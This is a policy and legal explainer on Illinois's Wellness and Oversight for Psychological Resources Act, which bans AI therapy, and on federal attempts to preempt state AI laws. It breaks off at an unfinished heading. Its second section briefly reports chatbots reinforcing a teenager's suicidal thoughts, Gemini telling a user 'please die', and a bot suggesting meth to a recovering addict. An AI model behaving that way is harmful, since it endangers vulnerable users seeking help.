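# Illinois's AI therapy law and federal preemption of state AI laws

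## What the Illinois law says and what preemption means

In August 2025, Illinois made it unlawful to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed human conducts it, and the ban explicitly covers AI. President Donald Trump and his allies in Congress have tried, both before and since, to stop states from regulating AI. The dispute is over whether the Illinois law is an AI regulation that the federal government can override or an ordinary rule about who may practise a profession.

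In the United States, the states, not the federal government, license doctors, psychologists and social workers. Chatbots, programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language, now do some of the same work. Some are general assistants that people confide in, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, while others, such as the app Ash, are marketed as therapy. Two states acted before Illinois: Utah tightened its rules in May 2025 without a ban, and Nevada passed limits similar to Illinois's that June, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*. By November 2026, seven states had bans: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). Trump's warnings do not seem to have slowed Illinois down. Six months after the president told states not to regulate AI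 more, Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but Illinois, other states forge ahead*, counted Illinois among those that were doing so.

### Who wrote the bill, and why

The law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (the Illinois Act). The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-IL) developed the bill, according to a June 2025 report in BenefitsPRO, a trade publication for benefits advisers. The chapter's *IL State Rep. Bob Morgan’s Ban on AI Therapists Secures Bipartisan Support* calls it "an initiative of NASW-IL." State representative Bob Morgan, a Democrat from Deerfield, filed the bill in January 2025, and Senator Ram Villivalam sponsored it in the Senate.

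Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), the bill's official history, records a House vote of 105 to 0 in April, a Senate vote of 56 to 0 in May, and a final House vote of 112 to 0 with one member voting present. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 1 August 2025, and it took effect the same day.

Morgan told a House committee in March 2025 that AI cannot exercise ethical judgment or recognise when a person is in crisis. He also said that the social workers' association was hearing from more and more users of online therapy who had not known they were talking to a chatbot, Aubrey reports in *Democratic lawmaker grows concerned with use of AI in health care*. In its campaign for the bill, the association's Illinois chapter, NASW-IL, wrote that a 14-year-old boy had died by suicide after a chatbot reinforced his suicidal thoughts, and that Google's Gemini had told a user to "please die".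 When Pritzker signed the bill, the state licensing agency cited a therapy chatbot that had recommended "a small hit of meth" to a former addict.

These examples are uneven evidence for this law. The former addict was fictional, and it is far from clear that the Act covers general-purpose assistants like Gemini. BenefitsPRO also noted contrary evidence from Australia, where a chatbot was found to improve symptoms in people waiting for eating disorder treatment.

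The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), the state's licensing agency, collaborated on the bill and now enforces it. Its announcement, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), presented the Act as protecting patients and also the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, focused on the mention of jobs in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain* (2025) and called the law a blend of legitimate safety concerns and economic protectionism.

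### What the Act forbids and allows

The central rule, section 20(a), bars any individual, corporation or entity from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. The rule covers offers made "through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence". The law defines therapy as any service provided to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. This definition is broad, largely because it includes the word "improve".

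Morgan's first draft of the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), introduced in January, had the same rule without the words about AI. Adding those words probably changed little. A chatbot is not an individual and cannot hold a licence, so a company selling one as a therapist would have broken the original rule too.

The law also limits how psychologists, social workers, counsellors, marriage and family therapists, psychiatric nurses and several other kinds of professionals use AI. They may use it for two kinds of work, provided they keep full responsibility for everything the system produces and everything it does with clients' data.

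- *Administrative support* is office work such as scheduling, billing and drafting messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice.
- *Supplementary support* is work closer to the client's care that still involves no therapeutic communication. Examples are keeping records and therapy notes, analysing anonymised data on clients' progress (subject to the professional's review), and finding outside resources or referrals.

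The Illinois law requires client consent only when a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI for supplementary support. The client must first receive written notice that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, then agree in writing, and can later withdraw that agreement. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI does not count as consent, nor does an agreement obtained by deception. A therapist who types up notes from memory and uses AI to tidy them does not need consent under this provision.

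Section 20(b) then lists four things that a licensed professional may not let AI do:

- make therapeutic decisions on its own;
- engage in "therapeutic communication" with clients directly;
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

"Therapeutic communication" includes advice as well as offering reassurance or empathy to a distressed person in a clinical or professional setting, if the purpose is to address that person's mental health.

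The Act does not apply to three things. The first is religious counselling, if clergy or other religious leaders give it as part of their duties, it is explicitly faith-based, and nobody presents it as clinical care. The second is peer support, meaning encouragement and guidance, without clinical intervention, from people who have lived through mental illness or addiction themselves. A chatbot has no such experience, so its support could hardly qualify. The third is self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy".

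Most of the uncertainty about the Act's scope comes from that last phrase. NASW-IL (2025) told its members that the Act covers any chatbot that offers diagnosis, advice or emotional support in a therapeutic manner, but not meditation and mood-tracking apps. Rinehart was less sure, and asked what regulators should do about a general-purpose system that responds with empathy when a user brings up a personal problem. In the Daily Herald's report, he also wondered whether a company could comply simply by posting a disclaimer. Mario Treto Jr., who heads IDFPR, would not discuss examples and said he would look at "the letter of the law".

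The law's limits on AI use bind only licensed professionals, a category that excludes physicians. Morgan's first draft included them, but a House committee amendment removed them in March 2025. The limits therefore apply to a psychiatric nurse but not to a psychiatrist. Travis Gilly of the Real Safety AI Foundation considers the exemption deliberate, in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks it matters because patients often describe anxiety, and have psychiatric drugs adjusted, at an ordinary doctor's visit. The abstract also reports that patients' consent to AI note-taking fell from 81.6 to 55.3 percent once they learned what the tool was, where the audio went and who had a commercial interest in it, which suggests that specific notice is worth having.

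Read literally, Section 20(a) prohibits psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, because it requires a licensed professional to conduct all therapy and physicians are no longer in that category. The legislature is unlikely to have intended this.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

IDFPR may investigate any actual, alleged or suspected violation. After a hearing, it can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, based on the harm and the circumstances, and the offender has 60 days to pay. The Act does not define a single violation, so the operator of a chatbot with a thousand Illinois users might have committed one violation or a thousand. The Act also has no rule-making clause, which IDFPR might have used to settle such points in advance. A milder bill in the Illinois General Assembly's 2023–2024 session, based on disclosure and consent, would have let the department adopt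 rules on AI in mental health services.

Treto told the Daily Herald that enforcement would start with complaints, which his staff would handle through the department's existing process for licensed and unlicensed practice. As of December 2026, there is no known fine, contested case or IDFPR rule under the Act, though an investigation might have closed without a public record.

The law's visible effect so far is that companies have left Illinois. Within days of the signing, Ash was blocking people in the state from creating profiles. Its notice said that the state was still working out its policies and that "in the meantime, we've decided not to operate in Illinois" (Axios, *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist*, 2025). Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said in September 2025 that some apps appeared to have pulled out (*Q&A with Sara Gerke*, published by the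 university's Institute of Government and Public Affairs). She doubted that a $10,000 penalty would deter companies much, and pointed out that people can still turn to ChatGPT for something close to therapy.

Illinois has also acted against Character.AI, though through a different office and in a different way. Users of the platform chat with invented characters, some of which present themselves as psychologists and therapists. In October 2026, the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, joined a coalition of 40 attorneys general in a filing in the company's bankruptcy (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The filing raised concerns about privacy and child safety, and the announcement does not connect it to the Act.

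In February 2026, Morgan himself filed a bill to loosen the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5003* (2026) would exempt clinical research at academic medical centres until 2030, but researchers could use AI only as an adjunct to licensed professionals and with approval from an ethics board. The bill went to a House subcommittee in March.

### Preemption and the police power

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes valid federal law prevail when the two conflict. If a court finds a state law preempted, the law stays on the books, but the state can no longer enforce it. A court can also find a single provision preempted and leave the rest of the law in effect.

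Express preemption occurs when Congress explicitly overrides state law in a statute, for instance by writing that "no state may enforce a law on such-and-such". The ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 and dropped would have been express preemption. Disputes in such cases are mostly about which state laws fit the statute's wording.

Conflict preemption needs no such clause. A court infers it when state law contradicts or obstructs federal law. If a federal statute required health apps to answer certain questions and a state forbade them to, a company could not obey both, and the state rule would give way. Obstruction is a looser standard, under which a company could obey both laws but the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to achieve. Both forms require a federal law that the state law conflicts with. That requirement is relevant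 to the December 2025 order, in which Trump directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws.

On the other side is the police power, the states' traditional authority to legislate for health, safety and welfare, which is the basis for professional licensing. The Illinois Act openly relies on this tradition, since its stated purpose is to ensure that "qualified, licensed, or certified professionals" deliver therapy. Kyle Hillman, the social workers' legislative director, told Axios that if someone opened a corner shop and claimed to be a clinical social worker, the department would shut it down pretty quickly, yet an algorithm could do the same thing unregulated.

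Hillman's comparison depends on treating the chatbot and the shopkeeper alike. Lawyers call a rule that does this a generally applicable law, meaning that it binds everyone who does a certain thing, whether or not they use AI. An AI-specific rule applies only because AI is used. A rough test is whether a person who did the same thing without AI would still break the rule. Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI, filed in May 2026, shows how a familiar objection can apply to a chatbot. According to White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, a key part of the state's argument is that a character gave out a false medical licence number, which a human impostor could also do.

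### Three cases under the Act

Section 20(a) forbids someone without a licence from offering therapy for depression in a Chicago office, even if no AI is involved. According to NASW-IL's guidance, a therapist who has lost a licence cannot carry on under a different job title, because the rule depends on the service and not on what the provider calls it.

Suppose a company sells Illinois residents a subscription to a chatbot that it advertises as a therapist. The same provision prohibits this, since no licensed individual conducts the therapy. The advertisement alone would violate the provision. Hiring a licensed therapist to monitor the conversations would not make the service legal, because that therapist would then be letting AI communicate directly with clients, which section 20(b) forbids.

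The remaining case is a licensed therapist who sees clients in person and lets software write a treatment plan. Section 20(a) does not prohibit this, since a licensed professional is conducting the therapy. The therapist violates section 20(b)(3) only by using the plan without reviewing and approving it. Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025), a law firm's guide, similarly says that professionals may endorse and deliver AI-written messages to clients if they judge them appropriate. The Act does not specify how careful the review must be.

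By the rough test above, section 20(b)(3) is AI-specific. It would not apply if a human assistant had drafted the plan and the therapist had signed it unread, though that might well be bad practice. Section 20(a) is generally applicable, even though it mentions AI, because the unlicensed person in the Chicago office breaks it without using a computer.

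## The 2025 moratorium proposal and the Illinois bill

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed to stop states from enforcing AI-specific rules for ten years, with exemptions for some generally applicable laws. They put the proposal in that year's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, in a section that gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with AI. At the time, Morgan's therapy bill still needed two floor votes to pass the Illinois legislature.

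### What the moratorium said

The moratorium's original wording, section 43201(c) of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from enactment. It broadly defined an AI system as any software, hardware or tool that runs on AI "in whole or in part", and an automated decision system as any computational process that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision.

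The ban covered enforcement only. States could still have passed AI laws, though they would have had little reason to, as Senator Maria Cantwell noted in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. The text also listed state laws that it would not touch:

- laws that mainly remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to deploy;
- laws that mainly streamline licensing, permits, zoning or procurement so that people adopt AI more easily;
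- laws that place no substantive requirement on AI (on its design, performance, data handling or civil liability, for example), unless federal law imposes the requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same way on non-AI systems with comparable functions;
- laws that charge no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

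The draft joined these exceptions with "and", so a hostile reader could have insisted that a law satisfy all of them.

People disagreed about how much state law the exception for generally applicable laws would preserve. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide from the free-market R Street Institute, Frazier and Thierer (2025) took it to mean that an ordinary consumer protection law against deception would still apply to AI. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee memo opposing the provision, called the exception worthless because it compared AI only with other "models and systems", when AI usually replaces a human being. The memo probably overstates the point, since courts try not to read a clause as having no effect. But its objection does hold for licensing laws, which compare a chatbot with a person.

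### From the committee to the Senate floor

At the committee's meeting on 13 May, Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, tried to strike the moratorium. The Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, defended it, as did Jay Obernolte and Laurel Lee, and they said Congress would work on its own bipartisan AI legislation, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The committee voted 29 to 24 to approve the part of the bill that contained the moratorium, Axios (2025) reported.

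Before the full House voted, the drafters reworded the ban to cover laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce" and to exempt laws that carry criminal penalties, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 22 May the House passed the whole budget bill by 215 votes to 214, so one switched vote would have defeated it. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the AI provision and would have opposed it, according to Axios' *Illinois AI laws at risk in U.S. budget bill* (2025).

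Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from reconciliation bills if they have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal funding. His version of 5 June would have withheld federal broadband grants under the BEAD programme from states that regulated AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, pointed out that it also dropped the exception for criminal laws.

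It is unclear how much choice this left the states. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Alvarez (2025) read Cruz's first version as a ban that applied whether or not a state took the money. Cruz later linked the moratorium more closely to $500 million in new grants, but Alvarez thought the change still put the full $42.5 billion programme at risk. On 21 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, let the provision stay in the bill, as Miller (2025) noted in *Then again, maybe not*, a post on the Illinois politics site Capitol Fax.

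By then the opposition included many Republicans. Gundani (2025), in a George Washington University brief that favours a moratorium, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the critics. According to Axios (2025), the Republican senators who resisted thought their own states had useful AI laws and disliked the threat to broadband grants. One was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects performers from AI copies of their voices. Inside Privacy reported that Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws. Blackburn then backed out, warning that the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove it.

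The Senate adopted that amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the ban. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after the deal collapsed, so the margin exaggerates the opposition. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, also blames its defeat on poor drafting and the reconciliation rules, and does not think nearly every senator objects to overriding state AI laws.

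The Illinois bill advanced during the same weeks. The dates below come from the accounts above and the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 1806* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Moratorium | Illinois bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | | Illinois House passes it, 105–0 |
| 14–15 May | US House committee approves it, 29–24 | Illinois Senate committee approves it, 13–0 |
| 22 May | US House passes it, 215–214 | Illinois Senate passes it, 56–0 |
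| 30 May | | Illinois House accepts the Senate's changes, 112–0 |
| 5 June | Cruz's version ties it to BEAD | |
| 24 June | | Legislature sends it to the governor |
| 1 July | US Senate removes it, 99–1 | |
| 1 August | | Governor signs it and it takes effect |

The US House voted on the moratorium proposal on the same day that the Illinois Senate voted on the therapy bill. The proposal failed a month before the Act took effect, so Illinois never had to enforce the Act under a moratorium.

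### Morgan's objection

Morgan responded to the House proposal on 16 May, the day after the Illinois Senate committee approved his bill, in a statement published in Miller's *Rep. Morgan calls congressional AI proposal ‘as dumb as it is risky’* (2025). His main argument was that, although federal preemption was not new, he could not think of another case in which the federal government had barred states from acting before passing any restrictions or standards of its own. He was most worried about AI in security infrastructure, crime and health care. On the same day, Illinois Attorney General Raoul joined the attorneys general who were urging Congress to drop the provision, according to his office's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Congress to Oppose Efforts* (2025).

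Morgan was wrong to say that the ban would apply "without exception", because the committee's text included exceptions. His claim about precedent is more accurate, but too broad.

*AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the moratorium with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. The act barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and reduced federal regulation of the same things. So Congress has preempted state rules before without adding new federal ones. The example is an imperfect match for Morgan's claim because the federal government had already regulated airlines for decades. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Frazier and Thierer cite, is a closer match. It stopped states from taxing internet access and created no federal tax instead.

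Both of those laws were far narrower than the moratorium. Bullock notes that after 1978 states kept their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and even the licensing of pilots. A ban on enforcing any state law that regulated aeroplanes would have been unthinkable. Bullock concludes that the moratorium was unprecedented because it combined a very broad ban with no federal policy. Morgan's argument is sound if limited to that combination.

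Bullock's practical objection is that nobody can divide power over a young technology between the federal government and the states in advance. If Congress had imposed a similar ban in the early days of electricity, the federal government would have ended up licensing electricians. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviewed how Congress had handled earlier technologies and likewise found that it need not settle the division all at once.

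### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the moratorium worried about the cost of complying with fifty different sets of rules. In May 2025, Frazier and Thierer's *1,000 AI Bills* (2025) counted a thousand AI bills introduced in the United States in just over four months. Their R Street guide describes a hypothetical in which New York and Illinois each pass a pending AI safety bill (the Illinois one was not Morgan's). A developer would then have to file two sets of reports and undergo regular outside audits, which a large company can manage more easily than a start-up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May that differing state rules were onerous. Frazier and Thierer also name Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, as a supporter. The White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks backed the pause too, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and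 Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

Supporters of the moratorium also argued that Chinese developers would gain if state rules slowed American developers down. Cruz made the strongest version of this argument after the proposal failed, when he named China among those who "hated the moratorium." The argument has some force for rules on how companies build their most capable models, but very little for a rule about who may offer therapy in Illinois.

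Critics replied that most bills never become law. Bullock judged that the state AI laws in force in late 2025 placed no significant burden on developers, but conceded that premature rules can be hard to undo. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* found that most of that year's laws dealt with specific harms and only 26 contained broad mandates for private companies. Alvarez accepted that small firms had a valid concern about compliance costs but thought the largest companies would gain at least as much from a ban. The patchwork argument is weaker for therapy than for most uses of AI because states already license therapists separately, so a human therapist who wants to see clients across the country faces the same problem.

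A person could want a national rule without supporting the moratorium. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Marketplace, in *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy*, that a federal approach would be preferable because uniform, more specific rules could lead to better outcomes. Wright expected the patchwork of state rules to continue. The reporter judged federal regulation unlikely, based on the House's attempt to ban state rules. Wright hoped for federally regulated chatbots that researchers had rigorously tested and humans monitored. The moratorium would not have created such a system.

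### Could Congress give the states this order?

Opponents also doubted that Congress had the power to impose the ban. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. Alvarez lists professional licensing among those powers, along with running elections and state courts, and considers the moratorium unconstitutional because it made no exception for them.

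The most relevant case is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not tell a state legislature what it can and cannot enact. A clause that begins by barring states from enforcing their laws closely resembles such an order.

Thierer answered the general objection in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* by noting that the Constitution gives Congress the lead role in protecting interstate commerce. That supports federal power over the AI market, but it does not settle whether Congress may use that power to give orders to states. *Murphy* contains a better reply. The Court approved of the Airline Deregulation Act, though it too is worded as a command to states, because in substance it gives airlines a right to operate free of certain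 state rules. A court could have read the moratorium as giving AI companies a similar right.

That reply would probably have saved most of the ban. It works less well for a state's rules about its own conduct, such as how its judges use AI to draft opinions, because those rules govern the state itself and not a private company. Cruz's broadband condition offered another way around the problem, since Congress can attach conditions to grants that states are free to refuse.

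### How far the Illinois bill figured in the debate

Hardly anyone in Washington seems to have cited the Illinois bill. The Illinois entry on Cantwell's list of state laws at risk was the state's law on digital replicas of performers. The Senate Commerce memo warned that companies could offer mental health counselling with no credentials, but it did not mention Illinois. Campaigners who wanted a mental health example used Utah, which already had a law in force. *Stop AI Preemption*, written by Branch for the advocacy group Public Citizen, cited Utah, as did Representative Doris Matsui (2025) in a letter that November. Morgan's own statement did not mention his therapy bill, although Miller introduced the statement by noting that Morgan had an AI proposal that year.

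While the moratorium was pending, reporters covering Illinois connected it to the therapy bill. On 10 June, Axios named the bill as one of three Illinois measures that the moratorium would nullify for a decade. Miller made the same connection on Capitol Fax on 23 June, after the parliamentarian's ruling.

Most national and trade press coverage appeared after Pritzker signed the bill, and some of it was inaccurate. Digital Health Insights' *New Illinois law prevents AI from becoming your new therapist* (2025) presented Illinois as taking advantage of the moratorium's defeat, but the legislature had finished work on the bill on 30 May, when the moratorium had passed the House and had a fair chance in the Senate. Engadget's *Illinois is the first state to ban AI therapists* attributed a ten-year moratorium to the Trump administration's new AI plan, apparently confusing the plan with the budget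 provision that the Senate had already removed.

Laws of this type became an explicit target that autumn. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, proposed a narrower, three-year bar on new state AI laws in four areas, including mental health. His essay on the plan, *Be It Enacted*, published in Hyperdimensional, does not name Illinois. The bar would have covered only rules aimed at AI developers, so states could still have regulated how mental health professionals use AI. Bullock thought the mental health category was much too broad and suggested limiting it to laws on AI that provides therapy or treatment, a description that would fit the Illinois Act quite well.

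### The defence bill

On 17 November 2025, reports emerged that House Republican leaders were considering trying again by adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. Trump endorsed the idea on social media the next day. A week later, when Bullock's essay appeared, the sponsors still had not published any text. This time they could not use reconciliation, so by Bullock's count they needed seven Democratic senators to reach 60 votes.

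State officials quickly organised against it. In a letter, 280 state lawmakers urged Congress to leave preemption out, according to MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025). A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general sent another letter stressing the risks to children, as Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* reports. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill would not include preemption, according to MLex's *US AI policy group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA* (2025). Nine days later Trump signed the December 2025 order.

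## Executive action against state AI laws since July 2025

Since July 2025, the Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress, first through a policy plan and then the December 2025 order. Neither changed the legal force of the Illinois Act.

### What the AI Action Plan says about states

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, nine days before Pritzker signed the Act, and some coverage of the signing linked the two. The plan's passage on state laws contains no ten-year moratorium, although Engadget reported that the plan included one. According to *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy in AGORA's public archive of AI policy documents, the federal government should keep AI-related funding away from states with "burdensome" AI regulations but leave states free to pass "prudent laws" that do not hold innovation back too much.

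The plan recommended that agencies that award AI-related grants consider a state's "regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the grant less effective. It also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, check whether state AI rules interfere with its work.

The passage does not define "burdensome" or "prudent", and the Illinois Act could plausibly be either. A safety rule based on professional licensing sounds prudent. But the plan also attributes health care's slow adoption of AI partly to distrust and complex regulation, and it calls for a "try-first" culture. A ban on AI therapy conflicts sharply with that approach. Even so, Illinois risked losing at most some grant money under the plan.

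### Why an order cannot preempt a state law

Trump took a harder line in his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which criticizes "50 discordant" state standards. The order says the administration must act against the most onerous state laws until Congress creates a national standard.

The order does not override any state law. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. Federal regulations can also preempt state law, but generally only if Congress gave the agency the power to make them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, notes that this order does not claim to preempt anything. If IDFPR fined a company for selling an AI therapist in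 Illinois, the company could not use the order as a defence.

Each of the order's tools therefore depends on something else to take effect, such as a court ruling or a statute that lets an agency attach conditions to a grant. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported in April 2026 that agencies had also missed the 11 March deadline for three steps, and described the timeline as tight for difficult policies that had to stand up in court. The table adds later information from WLF (2026), a Washington Legal Foundation commentary, and Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026).

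| Instruction in the order | Due | Latest known position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department to create the AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished as of 22 June |
| Commerce Department to bar listed states from some BEAD money | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished as of 29 September |
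| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its statute overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposed in July |
| FCC to consider a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list in June |

The order exempts child safety laws only from the legislative proposal it directed White House advisers to write. As Bullock notes, the exemption does not limit lawsuits or conditions on grants.

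### The list of "onerous" laws

The BEAD restriction and the FCC's work both depend on the Commerce list. At a minimum, the list must include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information. The Illinois Act does not obviously fit either category. The department may also list any other law that it thinks conflicts with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It could list the Illinois Act on that basis, but the Act would remain enforceable.

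The department appears to have missed its March deadline for publishing the list, although some websites reported otherwise. In April 2026, The Next Web (2026) wrote that the department had published the list on time and had flagged laws in Colorado, California and New York. Axios found five days later that the department had neither completed nor announced the list, and the WLF commentary confirmed in June that it was still missing. In September, Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported that the government had yet to specify which states would lose money over "onerous" AI laws. No known official list names Illinois, and The Next Web's report did not mention the state either.

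### Broadband money and other grants

The order targets BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after states have paid to build broadband networks. States can use it for purposes such as mapping coverage and helping people get online. These funds total about $21 billion, roughly half of the programme's budget.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, postponed its guidance on 6 March. It wanted more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Its September notice only set up another round of bidding for places that still lacked service. The next day, a spokesperson said that guidance on other uses would come once the agency had a better idea of the new round's cost.

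That could take until June 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) gives maximum times of 97 days to settle the list of locations, 90 for bidding and 90 for federal approval. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the new round could cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion. If so, the administration would have much less money to withhold.

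Roll Call reported in late September that Illinois had not signed its main BEAD agreement, although almost every other state had. Roll Call did not attribute the delay to the state's AI laws.

Whether the government may withhold the money is uncertain. Bullock argues mainly that Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD funds and did not authorise NTIA to withhold them for unrelated policy reasons. The order connects AI laws to BEAD by asserting that a patchwork of them threatens broadband projects. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously for laws on AI companies' transparency, and the claim is even less plausible for a law on who may conduct therapy.

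States also have a recent precedent in a November 2025 ruling by a federal court in Rhode Island against the Department of Transportation, which had required grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. The court held that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on conditions attached to federal spending.

The BEAD statute is more favourable to the government, though. It exempts NTIA's decisions from the usual law against arbitrary agency action, and in lawsuits brought under the statute, courts can essentially overturn those decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would probably have to argue that these limits don't apply to a claim that NTIA exceeded its powers, and courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances.

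Bullock still considers the funding provisions the part of the order most likely to influence states, because the prospect of a years-long delay might deter a legislature even if the state would eventually win. The pressure would be greater on small conservative states, which need the money more than California or New York. Illinois, a large state with a Democratic governor, is more like those two.

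The order also tells every federal agency to review its discretionary grants, which make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion the federal government gives state and local governments each year. Agencies are to consider whether they can require a state with a conflicting AI law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law while it receives the grant. This provision has no deadline and does not require the law to be on the Commerce list. Illinois could therefore be asked to stop enforcing the Act to receive a grant unrelated to therapy. Whether an agency could lawfully demand that would depend on the statute authorizing the grant.

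### The lawsuits

The order allows the AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's judgment. That judgment does not bind a court. Bullock doubted that the argument from existing federal regulations would help much, since companies could already have sued on that basis and, as of December 2025, did not seem to have done so against the best-known state AI laws.

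The Justice Department's first success came in Colorado. The state's AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful unequal treatment resulting from the use of an AI system. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days after that, according to the WLF commentary. Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

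This was a victory, but it is weak evidence of what would happen in Illinois. Colorado agreed to stop enforcing its law before the court acted, and many of the state's politicians wanted to get rid of the law. Governor Polis, who had signed it, supported federal preemption partly for that reason, according to Bullock. In Illinois, by contrast, no legislator voted against the Act.

The Justice Department also had the advantage of joining a lawsuit a company had already brought. Andy Jung of the technology policy group TechFreedom argues in the WLF commentary that the department would find it harder to bring cases alone. An AI therapy company would be the natural plaintiff in Illinois, but Ash responded to the Act by leaving the state.

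In August 2026, the department also made a filing on Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Minnesota's law resembles the Illinois Act more closely than Colorado's did, because it bans a particular service. The task force on AI misuse that the department set up in November 2026 gives it no new grounds for challenging a state law.

### Does the Illinois Act burden interstate commerce?

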